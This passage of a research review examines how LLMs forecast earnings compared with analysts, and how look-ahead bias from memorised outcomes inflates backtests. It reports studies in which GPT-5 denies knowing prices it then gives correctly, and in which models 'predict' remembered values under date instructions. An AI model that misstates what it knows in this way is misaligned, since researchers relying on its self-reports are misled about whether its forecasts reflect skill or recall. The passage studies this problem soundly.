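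A press release differs from two anonymous tables because the company writes it, chooses which results to put at the top, and often includes adjusted earnings alongside the GAAP figures. Li and colleagues gave the releases to GPT-4 with plain prompts, without the guided steps of the Chicago study, and asked it to forecast EPS as a number.

GPT-4's errors were larger than the analysts' on average, though its forecast was closer to the actual figure in more than a quarter of cases. Two equally good forecasters would each be closer about half the time, so GPT-4 did clearly worse. It was still closer in a large number of cases, but these help an investor only if the investor can identify them in advance, which Li and colleagues tried to do with a reliability score.

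The model did even worse on direction, where it was right 47.7% of the time and the analysts 71.1%. With only two possible answers, reversing every forecast would have given a better score. The model may have relied too heavily on companies' favorable descriptions of their own results, but a score so close to 50% could also come from forecasts that contained almost no information.

Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4's forecasts were more accurate when the figures it relied on overlapped more with those that analysts used. For Marlow, analysts might watch the order book and the stock of unsold pumps, because these usually move before profits do. A model that relied on revenue growth and the dividend instead would have read the release correctly but missed these earlier signs. The Chicago design largely avoided this problem, because two standard statements offer few figures to choose from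 and the same few ratios suit most companies.

The overlap does not prove that copying analysts' choices would make the model more accurate. Some companies have an obvious key figure and predictable earnings, so GPT-4 and the analysts would both pick the same metric and forecast well. A researcher could test this by giving the model the analysts' preferred metrics for a random half of the companies and seeing whether its forecasts for them improved.

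### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-4 led analysts by about 8 points in the Chicago study and trailed them by 23 in Li and colleagues' press-release study, a difference of 31 points. Most of that difference comes from the analysts, who scored 18 points higher in the press-release study than in the Chicago one, while GPT-4 scored about 13 points lower. An explanation that concerns only the model can therefore account for less than half of it.

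The prompt is one possible explanation. In the Chicago study, guiding GPT-4 through the analysis in steps raised its accuracy by eight percentage points. If the same guidance raised its score on press releases by as much, it would reach about 56%, still 15 points below the analysts.

Li and colleagues suggest look-ahead bias as another possible reason for the differing results. They cite *Caution Ahead* (2023), which argues that this bias and poor numerical reasoning account for much of AI models' apparent superiority in accounting and finance. If GPT-4 partly remembered the outcomes in the Chicago sample, its 60% score would be too high. Kim and colleagues tested this by forecasting 2023 earnings, which companies reported after the model's cutoff, and GPT-4 scored 59.0% to the analysts' 53.1%. That test was small, and it does not explain why analysts score 53% in one study and 71% in the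 other.

The same test helps to rule out improvement by analysts over time as the cause. The Chicago sample starts in 1983 for analysts and the press releases date from around 2023, but analysts also scored 53% on 2023 earnings.

The remaining differences are the companies, the horizon and the scoring. Li and colleagues worked from press releases announcing quarterly results, whereas the Chicago forecasts looked a full year ahead. Bradshaw and colleagues found that analysts' advantage over a random walk is largest when the year-end is close, so a shorter horizon should favour them. The 1,000 companies may also have been easier to follow than the Chicago ones. Comparing GAAP forecasts with GAAP results is fairer to analysts than the Chicago method, although the Chicago checks suggest that this alone makes less than a point of difference. Because these differences are between two separate studies,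 nobody can say how much each contributes. Finding out would take a study that gave the same model both the accounts and the press release for the same companies, and scored everyone in the same way.

### Newer models against analysts

The later contests mostly compare amounts rather than directions. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), using 45,964 quarterly reports filed between 2001 and 2024. In the fullest version of the test, a model read management's discussion of the quarter, the company's ranking against others that filed on the same day, and a summary of analysts' forecasts. It then forecast GAAP EPS for the next quarter. The researchers compared its forecasts with analysts' GAAP forecasts, which avoids the street-earnings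 problem.

The strongest models had a smaller error than the median individual analyst on 40% to 43% of occasions, where equal skill would give about 50%. They beat the most accurate analyst on 22% to 25%, which is more impressive than it sounds, because the most accurate analyst on each occasion is known only afterwards. The models had the advantage of reading the new report, which came out after the analysts made their forecasts, and many of the outcomes were old enough to be in the models' training data. However, these models were far weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

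Beating the median analyst is also easier than beating the consensus. Suppose Marlow's five analysts forecast $3.30, $3.40, $3.45, $3.60 and $4.10, and it earns $3.60. Their errors are 30, 20, 15, 0 and 50 cents, so the median error is 20 cents. A model that forecasts $3.42 misses by 18 cents and beats the median analyst. But it loses to the consensus, whether that is the median forecast of $3.45, which missed by 15 cents, or the mean of $3.57, which missed by three. Combining forecasts partly cancels out individual errors, and Kim and colleagues' consensus benefited from this.

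Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the model started from the analysts' mean and could only adjust it. The share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but the average error also rose. Only one model in this version, a small one adapted for finance, beat the median analyst more than half the time, at 52.5%. A model can evidently produce numbers like an analyst's without being as accurate, which is a reason for caution about the metric overlap that Li and colleagues found.

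AI systems that search the web have been tested on work closer to an analyst's job. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by four of these "deep research" agents with professional reports on 25 large US companies for the first two quarters of fiscal 2025. The researchers, who work at JPMorgan Chase, asked each agent to write a full report in the style of the professional one. They measured forecast error as the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the average of the two, so a forecast of $3.80 for Marlow when it earns $3.60 is off by 5.4%. The table gives the average errors for the agents and for one of the two professional firms. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

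| Forecast item | OpenAI (o3) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Perplexity | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.7% | 22.6% | 18.7% | 23.9% | 10.6% |
| EBITDA | 12.1% | 22.5% | 10.8% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| Operating income | 16.8% | 29.2% | 19.3% | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Net income | 16.6% | 21.6% | 14.3% | 18.8% | 7.4% |
| Free cash flow | 18.5% | 9.5% | 12.6% | 15.6% | 51.9% |
| EPS | 39.1% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
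| Overall | 21.5% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 27.6% | 17.1% |

The professionals were much better on every line from revenue to net income, but they led Grok overall by less than half a percentage point because they did so badly on free cash flow. If the six items had equal weight, Grok would be ahead, with an average error of 17.1% against the professionals' 18.3%. The professionals' error on EPS is also strange. It was 27.6%, against 7.4% for net income, but the two should be similar because large companies' share counts rarely change much in a year. Comparing adjusted forecasts with GAAP results would produce this gap, and so might forecasts that covered different companies for each item. Until someone explains the gap, the near-tie on EPS is weak evidence that the agents had caught up.

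These agents may also have had an unfair advantage. Haque and colleagues produced the AI reports after the professional ones, in some cases after the company had published its results. They told the agents to use nothing dated later than the professional report, and nearly all the cited sources met that rule, but the agents may have read later sources without citing them. If any agents did see the results, the professionals' lead on revenue and profit is even more convincing.

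For 2026 models, the closest test of forecasts after the knowledge cutoff is *FinCutBench* (2026). It counts a quarterly EPS forecast as a hit if it falls within five cents or 10% of the actual figure, whichever is larger, and compares the models with simple rules such as repeating the figure from the same quarter a year earlier. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 54.3% on quarters before its cutoff and 36.3% on those after. Lost memory may explain little of this 18-point drop, because a separate 72-billion-parameter model fell from 44.7% to 29.0% on the same comparison. Qwen's drop was 2.3 points larger, a difference that could easily be chance. Luna, a second 2026 model, had an extra drop of 12.3 points, which chance explains less easily.

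The later quarters in Qwen's test were harder to forecast. The error measure for the year-earlier rule rose by about two-thirds between the two periods, and analysts would probably have found the later quarters harder too. Comparing a model's score from one period with analysts' scores from another is therefore not very informative. No published study yet appears to compare the strongest models of late 2026 with analysts on the same quarters, after the models' cutoffs and using the same definition of earnings.

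## Look-ahead bias: when a model may already know the outcome

GPT-4's training data may have included many of the earnings results it was asked to forecast, along with a great deal of commentary about them. The analysts forecast each year's earnings before anyone knew them, whereas GPT-4 made its main forecasts in 2024 about years that were already over. If it was trained on the results, part of its 60% score measures memory rather than analysis, and memory wouldn't help an investor predict next year's earnings.

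### What counts as look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias occurs when information that was not available at the time of the forecast makes the results of a historical test look better than they should. Traditionally, this information enters through the test data, as when a researcher tests a rule on revised figures that nobody had at the time. An LLM can introduce the bias even when the test data contain no later information, if its training covered what happened next.

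Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define the bias by splitting every outcome into two parts:

outcome = best forecast from the information available at the time + surprise

Information available at the time cannot predict surprises, so a set of forecasts that correlates with them has look-ahead bias. Suppose Marlow and 99 similar companies all look likely to repeat last year's earnings, and then unforeseeable strikes hit half of them. A forecaster who predicted lower earnings mainly at those 50 has used later information, even if the stated reasons are sensible.

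Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, define look-ahead bias by comparing the model with a hypothetical twin, trained in the same way but only on information from before the forecast date. If the twin would give a different answer, the original's answer depends on later information. This definition also covers cases in which the extra knowledge makes the answer worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, found that GPT-3.5 judged past headlines more profitably when the company names were removed. They concluded that the model's knowledge of the companies distracted it from the news, and that this hurt its performance more than hindsight helped.

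Look-ahead bias differs from overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples as if they were general rules and then does badly on new ones. Researchers catch overfitting by testing on examples they held back from training, as Kim and colleagues did with their neural network. They could not do the same with GPT-4, because OpenAI had chosen its training text.

A model can legitimately use general knowledge that was available at the date of the forecast. People knew long before 1968 that a pile of unsold stock often ends in price cuts, so a model that applies this to Marlow is using expertise. "Companies with heavy debts did badly in 2008" is also a general statement, but using it in a forecast dated 2007 would be look-ahead bias.

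Using only training text from before the test period doesn't always prevent look-ahead bias. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a model trained only on articles about companies that survived to some later date. Small companies often close after a bad year, so the articles would over-represent small companies that did well, and the model would be too optimistic about other small companies.

### A 2020 forecast made in 2024

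Look-ahead bias is hardest to judge when the model reasons well. Suppose Marlow's third year is 2019 and it publishes its accounts in early February 2020. In 2024 a researcher gives them to an LLM and asks whether earnings will rise or fall in 2020. The model answers that earnings will fall, because a pandemic will close building sites, customers will put off buying pumps, and an operating margin of 8.9% leaves little protection. The reasoning is coherent and the conclusion may well be right, but the answer still shows look-ahead bias, because in early February nobody could know that the outbreak in China would shut down much of the world economy. The same answer would have been legitimate if Marlow had published its accounts in April.

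That answer at least mentions the pandemic. The model might instead mention supply problems, or judge a thin margin more harshly than it would for another year, and a reader couldn't tell either response from ordinary caution.

Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls (in which executives present results) from September to November 2019. They told it to use only information available by the date of the call and asked for the company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it appeared in 12.2%, so the instruction reduced this most obvious form of leakage by less than half.

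A comparison between years gave subtler evidence of look-ahead bias. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the risks the model listed for 2019 from calls in late 2018, and in 8.0% of those for 2020. A careful forecaster might mention an epidemic as a remote possibility in any year, but had no reason in autumn 2019 to mention one nearly four times as often as a year earlier. When Sarkar and Vafa added "supply chain" to the search, the share was 19.7% for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020.

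Their other test used elections that were almost ties, which they assumed nobody could predict. Llama 2 read the biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022, then picked the more likely winner. It was right 70% to 80% of the time even where the margin was between 0.5% and 2%. This is weaker evidence than the COVID-19 result because the biographies came from Ballotpedia, a website that updates its pages. A biography downloaded after the election could reveal who won.

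### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested memory directly by giving GPT-4o, the 2024 successor to GPT-4 Turbo, only the name of a statistic and a date. They compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023, before its October 2023 knowledge cutoff, with its answers for the following 17 months.

| Request to GPT-4o | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
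| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500, days with the right direction | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 98.5% right | 28.8% right |

GPT-4o's average error for the monthly change in US jobs was 0.00% over the last ten years before the cutoff and 97% after it.

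A small error alone does not prove that a model recalled the outcome. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the previous two days' closing values, it came within 0.64% of the S&P 500 after the cutoff, nearly as close as before it. The index rarely moves far in a day, so recent values are enough for a close estimate. But GPT-4o got the direction right on only 54% of those days, compared with 81% before the cutoff. Kim and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to forecast direction.

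GPT-4o recalled the share prices of large companies better than those of small ones. Over the ten years before the cutoff, it got the direction of monthly price changes right 79.5% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 48.6% for the smallest. Its average error was 0.4% on Meta's share price but 36% on Apple's. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices are diluted in the training text. Share splits may also have contributed. Data providers adjust old prices downwards after a split, and Apple has split its shares several times while Meta never has. GPT-4o's answers for Apple were mostly too low, as one would expect if it had learned some of the adjusted prices. If so, the test understates how much it had memorised.

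*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found patchier recall in Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The model recalled quarterly unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War. Its figures for growth in GDP and industrial production followed the business cycle but missed most of the quarterly swings. The contrast with GPT-4o on GDP may come from the model or the prompt. It may also come from the measure, because Crane and colleagues asked for annualised growth over a single quarter, which is much more erratic than growth over a year.

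Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and revise it later. In the Federal Reserve study, Claude's figures mixed the two, whichever one the researchers requested. Crane and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that its figure for one quarter leaned towards what happened in the next, even when they told it to ignore later information. For a typical past date, it was also quite likely to treat at least one major statistic as published when it was not yet out. A model can therefore have look-ahead bias without recalling the exact figure, because an imprecise memory may be enough to tilt a forecast towards "rise" or "fall".

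These tests show that models remember a great deal of financial data. But none of them asked for companies' earnings, so they don't show how well GPT-4 remembered the numbers that Kim and colleagues asked it to forecast.

### Telling a model to pretend

Many researchers try to prevent look-ahead bias by telling the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked it for GDP growth up to 2023. The result depended on where they put the instruction. When it was only in the system message, which sets the model's general behaviour, GPT-4o answered for 50 of the 51 later quarters with an average error of 0.05 points, so it was plainly relying on memory. When the question itself repeated the instruction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters and was less accurate on the rest.

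Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret the refusals, even though they look like obedience. The outputs alone don't show whether a correct forecast came from skill or memory, or whether a wrong one was an honest attempt or the model pretending not to know the outcome.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, did not give the model the option of refusing to answer. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026, including monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. For each number, the model chose among four values spaced roughly one typical monthly change apart. The researchers scored only the numbers that the model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value, and on these guessing would score about 27%. They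 then asked the questions again with two versions of each value, so that the model also had to choose whether to answer as known or as a guess.

GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the scored facts but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 61% of the facts it denied knowing. When asked for Intel's closing share price in January 2021, it chose the option that denied knowing the price and gave $55.51, which was correct. When told to assume the date was 31 December 2020, it again denied knowing the price and "predicted" $55.51.

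Across the benchmark, telling GPT-5 to assume a date cut its claims to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often when given a date, but its accuracy also barely changed. So the instruction mainly affects how a model labels its answer. GPT-4o's refusals in the GDP test probably had a similar cause, because in this benchmark, where it could not refuse, it was as accurate with the date as without it.

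Dropping every fact a model claims to know does not reliably remove look-ahead bias from a historical test. When Qian and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, 46% of the facts from the period it knew about remained, and it was right on 75% of them, compared with 33% for later dates. Using the developer's stated cutoff was safer but sometimes stricter than necessary. Llama 3.3 did no better than chance on facts after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, so a researcher relying on the stated date would lose more than two years of usable data.

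Choosing among four values is easier than producing one without options, and a model can sometimes find the right one by extending a trend. That may be why GPT-5 scored 39%, rather than 27%, when predicting facts from after its knowledge cutoff. But trends cannot explain a drop from about 83% to 39% on the same kind of question.

Forecasts made in real time suggest how much look-ahead bias can matter. In *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed study, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts for past dates were comparable to standard benchmarks when a prompt set the date. But its forecasts of inflation that had not yet happened were largely inaccurate and out of date.

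### The Chicago study's defence

Kim and colleagues argued that GPT-4 could not have used its memory of the outcomes, rather than asking it to pretend not to know them. They cited the anonymous accounts, GPT-4's failure to identify the companies, its score on 2023 earnings and its poor results in crisis years.

In other studies, models often identified companies after their names were removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, dates and numbers from chief executives' speeches on earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in 66% of cases for large companies and 31% for small ones. One masked speech described, in general terms, production bottlenecks, design centres, a change in the tax laws and a big order held up before shipment. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the date as the first quarter of 2018. In Sarkar and Vafa's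 test, GPT-4 identified 70% of companies when only the company's name was removed from the call, and 61% when product names were removed too.

These results apply only partly to the Chicago study, because the clues in a speech are mostly words, and the Chicago accounts contained no words beyond standard labels. Companies are also harder to identify from shorter texts. Given single masked headlines about the largest tenth of companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time, five times the rate of random guessing. But always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

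The Chicago accounts kept their figures, which can hint at the decade. The ratio of tax to profit is one clue, since the main US federal corporate tax rate was 46% in the early 1980s and has been 21% since 2018. GPT-4's training data probably also included research on which ratios predict earnings, such as Ou and Penman's 1989 study. That research was not available to anyone forecasting earnings for 1975, and removing names from the accounts does not remove it from the model. Anonymity therefore makes recall much less likely but does not rule out look-ahead bias.

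Kim and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could identify the accounts anyway. They gave it 10,000 sets and asked for the ten most likely company names and the most likely year for each. The right name was among the ten 0.07% of the time, about the rate expected from picking ten of the 15,401 companies at random. GPT-4 almost always listed the same famous companies, such as Tesla, Facebook and Amazon. It got the year right 2.95% of the time, and nearly all its guesses were 2019, 2020 or 2021. It did similarly poorly in a smaller test with the chain-of-thought prompt.

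This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not recognising companies and recalling what happened to them, but it doesn't exclude every use of memory. Annual reports often print several years of results side by side, so a model might faintly remember which number followed a given series without knowing which company it belonged to. Naming one company out of 15,401 is also much harder than choosing between "rise" and "fall", so a memory too weak for the first task might still help with the second. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that failing to draw out a memory in one way doesn't show that it can't be drawn out in another. This is why others look for statistical traces of memory, as Gao, Jiang and Yan do in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025).

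The most direct test used 2023 earnings, which companies published in early 2024. GPT-4 scored 59.0%, a point above its average for the previous ten years. However, OpenAI first gave the model's cutoff as April 2023 and later as December 2023, by which time most companies had reported three quarters of the year. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with an earlier version whose cutoff was definitely April and got similar results.

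Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to checking a large sample from before the cutoff against a small one from after it, because the comparison can easily miss a real memory effect. An average year in the Chicago sample has about 2,800 companies, which gives a margin of error of nearly two points either way. Sarkar and Vafa point out that earnings are also more predictable in some years than in others, so a model could lose the benefit of memory in an easy year and still score the same.

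The neural network helps with this second problem because it faced the same year with no knowledge of the future. It scored 59.1% on 2023 earnings, 0.14 points ahead of GPT-4, the same lead it had over the whole sample. If memory had raised GPT-4's earlier scores, that lead should have been larger in 2023. However, this depends on which of the study's figures are correct. In the year-by-year appendix, which conflicts with the overall totals, GPT-4 was ahead of the network in all 54 earlier years and fell behind in 2023, the first year it couldn't have read about. That is consistent with a small memory effect, but the effect would be only about a point, whereas GPT-4 beat the analysts by about six points in 2023.

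Kim and colleagues argue that a model with hindsight would have done unusually well in 2008 and 2020, because it would know that most companies suffered. GPT-4 did worse than usual in both years, so it was not reasoning from a pandemic it had read about, as the model in the Marlow example did. But this is not separate evidence from its failure to guess the year, since a model that doesn't know the year can't apply what it knows about that year. It also provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 remembers individual companies in ordinary times.

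The study also found that GPT-4 was more accurate for large companies, probably because they are easier to forecast. Memory could produce the same pattern if GPT-4, like GPT-4o, remembered famous companies better. But for companies one standard deviation smaller, accuracy was 3.4 points lower for GPT-4 and 5.5 points lower for the network, which had no memory to draw on.

Bradford Levy of the same business school, who wrote *Caution Ahead*, is much more sceptical of such results. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, altering the figures in financial statements reduced LLMs' accuracy to chance, which led to the conjecture that the models had been relying on memory. If someone changed Marlow's revenue from $560m to $563m, an analyst would reach the same verdict, but a model that was matching the figures to a remembered report might no longer find a match.

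How much this proves depends on the size of the changes. Large changes would destroy the trends that any forecaster needs, and accounts that no longer add up could reduce the accuracy even of a model that had not memorised them. Levy's result is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 test, in which GPT-4 could not have memorised the outcomes and did about as well as before. Repeating the alterations on accounts whose outcomes came after the cutoff would help to show whether memory explains the result, because a fall to chance there could not be due to lost memory.

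Kim and colleagues' defence therefore holds up fairly well for GPT-4, subject to the unexplained inconsistencies that led them to withdraw the study. It may not hold for a newer model given the same accounts. GPT-5 recalled 76% of the scored facts in FinDendro, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, so anyone who repeats the experiment with a stronger model has to repeat the memory tests too.

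## Testing for memory and removing it

A model that remembers an outcome may still base its forecast on the text or accounts in the prompt, so researchers judging a forecasting study need to know whether memory improved the forecasts, and by how much. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan propose a test for this that works on any model whose developer reveals the probabilities behind its answers.

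### Asking with only a name and a date

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765m government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. A model that classifies the headline as good news today may be inferring this from the loan, or it may be recalling the rise in the share price from its training data.

Gao and colleagues therefore ask a second question without the headline. They give the model Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and ask whether the closing price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown" from memory, and the researchers read the probability it assigns to each answer. Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

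The score, Lookahead Propensity (LAP), is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". For Kodak it is almost 1. If a model gave Marlow 0.05 for "up", 0.03 for "down" and 0.92 for "unknown", the LAP would be 0.08. LAP measures how much probability the model puts on "up" or "down", not whether its answer is right, so 0.9999 for "down" would have given Kodak the same score.

To check that the commitment reflected memory, Gao and colleagues tested whether "up" minus "down" predicted the next day's return without any news. It did in the half of cases with the higher LAP but not in the other half.

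LAP also falls to almost nothing for dates that the model's training data cannot cover. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), the conference slides for the study, reports an average LAP for headlines of 0.88 in 2020 and 0.000 in 2024, after Llama's stated cutoff of December 2023. But the average had already fallen to 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023, which fits the evidence from FinDendro that Llama 3.3's knowledge of financial facts ends well before the stated cutoff.

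### From memory to contamination

The second step tests whether the forecasts are better where the model remembers more. Gao and colleagues estimate this regression:

Y = b1·forecast + b2·LAP + b3·(LAP × forecast)

The first application follows an earlier study of trading on headlines. Y is the share's next-day return, and the forecast is 1 if the model calls the headline good, 0 if neutral and −1 if bad. A one-point increase in the forecast is associated with a change of b1 + b3·LAP in the return. If the model only reads the headline, its forecasts should be about as useful on days it remembers as on days it doesn't, and b3 should be near zero. A positive b3 means the forecasts are more useful where the model remembers the outcome, which suggests contamination.

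In the second application, Llama read the start of companies' earnings calls and predicted their capital spending (money spent on things like buildings and machines) two quarters later, measured as a percentage of assets. Asked from memory about Amazon's spending in the third quarter of 2020, it gave "up" a probability of 0.97. Spending had risen from 5.5% to 9.0% of assets.

| | Headlines and returns | Earnings calls and capital spending |
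|---|---|---|
| Cases before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Average LAP | 0.414 | 0.028 |
| Effect of one forecast step, ignoring LAP | 0.209 points | 0.547 points |
| Effect where LAP is 0 (b1) | 0.141 points | 0.534 points |
| Extra effect where LAP is 1 (b3) | 0.162 points | 0.512 points |
| Effect of one forecast step after the cutoff | 0.436 points | 0.230 points |

Both values of b3 are statistically significant, though the one for capital spending barely is. In each application, the forecast is about twice as informative when the model is certain it knows the outcome as when it recalls nothing.

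Gao and colleagues report that raising LAP by one standard deviation strengthens the forecast's effect by 32% for headlines and 12% for capital spending. Multiplying b3 by the average LAP better shows how much memory contributed overall. For headlines that is 0.067 of 0.209 points, or about a third. For capital spending it is 0.014 of 0.547 points, or less than 3%, because Llama rarely recalled anything about a company's spending. Neither share applies directly to earnings, which GPT-4 forecast in the Chicago study, because earnings are an accounting figure like capital spending but get much more press coverage.

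After the cutoff, b3 was not statistically significant in either application. This is only weak confirmation, because LAP was below 0.0001 for every headline in 2024 and varied so little that the regression had almost no chance of detecting an interaction. The forecasts still predicted returns and spending after the cutoff, so they contained some real information.

### Objections to the test

Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, praised the test but argued that it can neither prove contamination nor rule it out. Suppose a model remembers half of all outcomes perfectly and makes unbiased forecasts of the rest without recall. In both groups, a forecast that is one point higher goes with an outcome that is one point higher, exactly for the remembered outcomes and on average for the others. The slope is therefore the same in both groups, and b3 is zero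 even though half of the forecasts are pure recall. The June 2026 version of the study excludes perfect recall by assumption, so a b3 of zero is reassuring only if that assumption holds.

The recall question also differs from the forecasting question, so a model may recall Kodak's jump when asked about the date but not use it when judging the headline. It may also answer "unknown" to the recall question but recall the jump once the prompt includes the headline. Jingyu He suggests hiding the company's identity in the forecasting prompt and checking whether the forecast moves away from the recalled direction.

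LAP may also partly measure fame. Large companies and crisis periods receive more coverage, which makes outcomes easier to remember but might also make headlines more informative. The study found that the slight lean towards "up" or "down" was still a statistically significant predictor of capital spending after the cutoff, when the model could not have remembered the outcomes. The lean may therefore reflect the kind of company, such as one that invests heavily. Jingyu He proposes asking the recall question with the wrong date or company, since a real memory effect should then disappear.

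### Telling the model what its scores are for

The wording of a forecasting prompt can change how much the model's answer relies on memory. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls by S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2024 and score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. They then repeated the task with one extra sentence telling the model that they would use the score to predict the share's return that month.

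Each month the portfolio bought the fifth of companies with the highest scores and bet against the fifth with the lowest. Before the model's October 2023 cutoff, the portfolio earned 1.07% a month with the plain prompt and 1.55% with the extra sentence. After the cutoff, it earned 2.24% and 2.27% a month, respectively.

The extra sentence contains no information about any company, so the gain had to come from information the model already had. If the sentence had only made the model read more carefully for clues about returns, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the model's scores of how much competition a company faced to predict EPS. The period after the cutoff covers only about fifteen months, so a small advantage could have gone undetected, but not one as large as before.

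Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model for a measurement without saying what it is for. Kim and colleagues could not do this, because their prompt asked GPT-4 for the earnings forecast itself.

### Testing only after the cutoff

The simplest remedy is to test the model only on outcomes from after its training cutoff. This removes the bias but leaves little data. Gao and colleagues' main test had 91,357 cases from the twelve years before the cutoff and 7,568 from the year after. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so researchers have to start collecting data again.

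One year of annual earnings provides thousands of results, but they all come from the same economy, so the sample can be smaller than the number of companies suggests. GPT-4's accuracy in the Chicago study varied widely from year to year. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which tests financial agents, cites evidence that short test periods make LLM trading strategies look better than they are.

Researchers also have to find the date when a model's knowledge actually ends. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that the knowledge of six models from 2026 ended three to six months before the date their developers gave. Using the official date for such models is safe but wastes data, whereas a date that is too early, like the first one OpenAI gave for GPT-4 Turbo, makes testing unsafe. *FinCutBench* uses a monthly bank of financial questions to find the actual date.

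Researchers can make some use of data from before a model's training cutoff by comparing models with different cutoffs. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 over the period covered by GPT-4o's training data but not GPT-3.5's. A gap in performance there could come from memory, but GPT-4o is also a better model. The study's other tests include a portfolio based entirely on the model's memory of past currency returns, which serves as a benchmark for the model's forecasts.

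### Removing names and numbers

Anonymising the text lets researchers keep the full history and the strongest models, but it removes names and numbers that help a reader interpret the rest. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that plans to lay off 10,000 employees. This is a bad sign at a failing retailer, but at a profitable technology company it may show discipline over costs. After anonymisation, the two announcements can be identical.

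Wu and colleagues measured the loss from anonymising text on 2,488 earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, which the model could not have memorised. The model scored how likely each company was to have its credit rating cut within a year, and they compared its scores on the original text with those on two anonymised versions. For one version, software replaced names, dates and figures with placeholders. For the other, an LLM masked the text, checked whether it could still identify the company or date, and rewrote the text if it could.

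| Version of the call | Rise in downgrade probability for a one-standard-deviation higher score | Companies the model could still name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points | – |
| Software placeholders | 4.7 points | 66.9% |
| Masked and rewritten by an LLM | 4.9 points | 9.0% |

Anonymising therefore reduced the score's predictive strength by about a fifth. The software version reduced it as much as the LLM version did and left two-thirds of the companies recognisable, so it was the worse method. When the software kept the numbers and masked everything else, the figure recovered to 5.8 points. It recovered equally well when the software kept only the names of people and organisations. The Chicago accounts kept their numbers, so Kim and colleagues probably lost less predictive strength by anonymising than someone who masks a whole earnings call would.

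Many researchers treat the gap between original and anonymised results as a measure of look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues show that the gap can appear where no such bias is possible. They also tested for bias in calls from the year before the cutoff, and the scores predicted downgrades no better for those calls than for later ones. In another part of the study, original news headlines also gave better return forecasts than anonymised ones. Glasserman and Lin had found the opposite with GPT-3.5, so the effect of removing names may depend on the model and the text.

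### Training only on older text

A point-in-time model learns only from text that existed by a given date, so it cannot remember what came later unless some of the text is misdated. Researchers can check for this by asking the model about later events. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), a model trained on text up to 1999 named none of the winners of five later US presidential elections.

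Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date reduces its quality. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), by Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, describes models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of dated text. Kelly and colleagues found that these models came close to ordinary open models of similar size, such as Google's Gemma 3 4B, but were behind on several tasks. The strongest commercial models are much larger, and there may not be enough old text to train an equivalent with a cutoff of, say, 2005.

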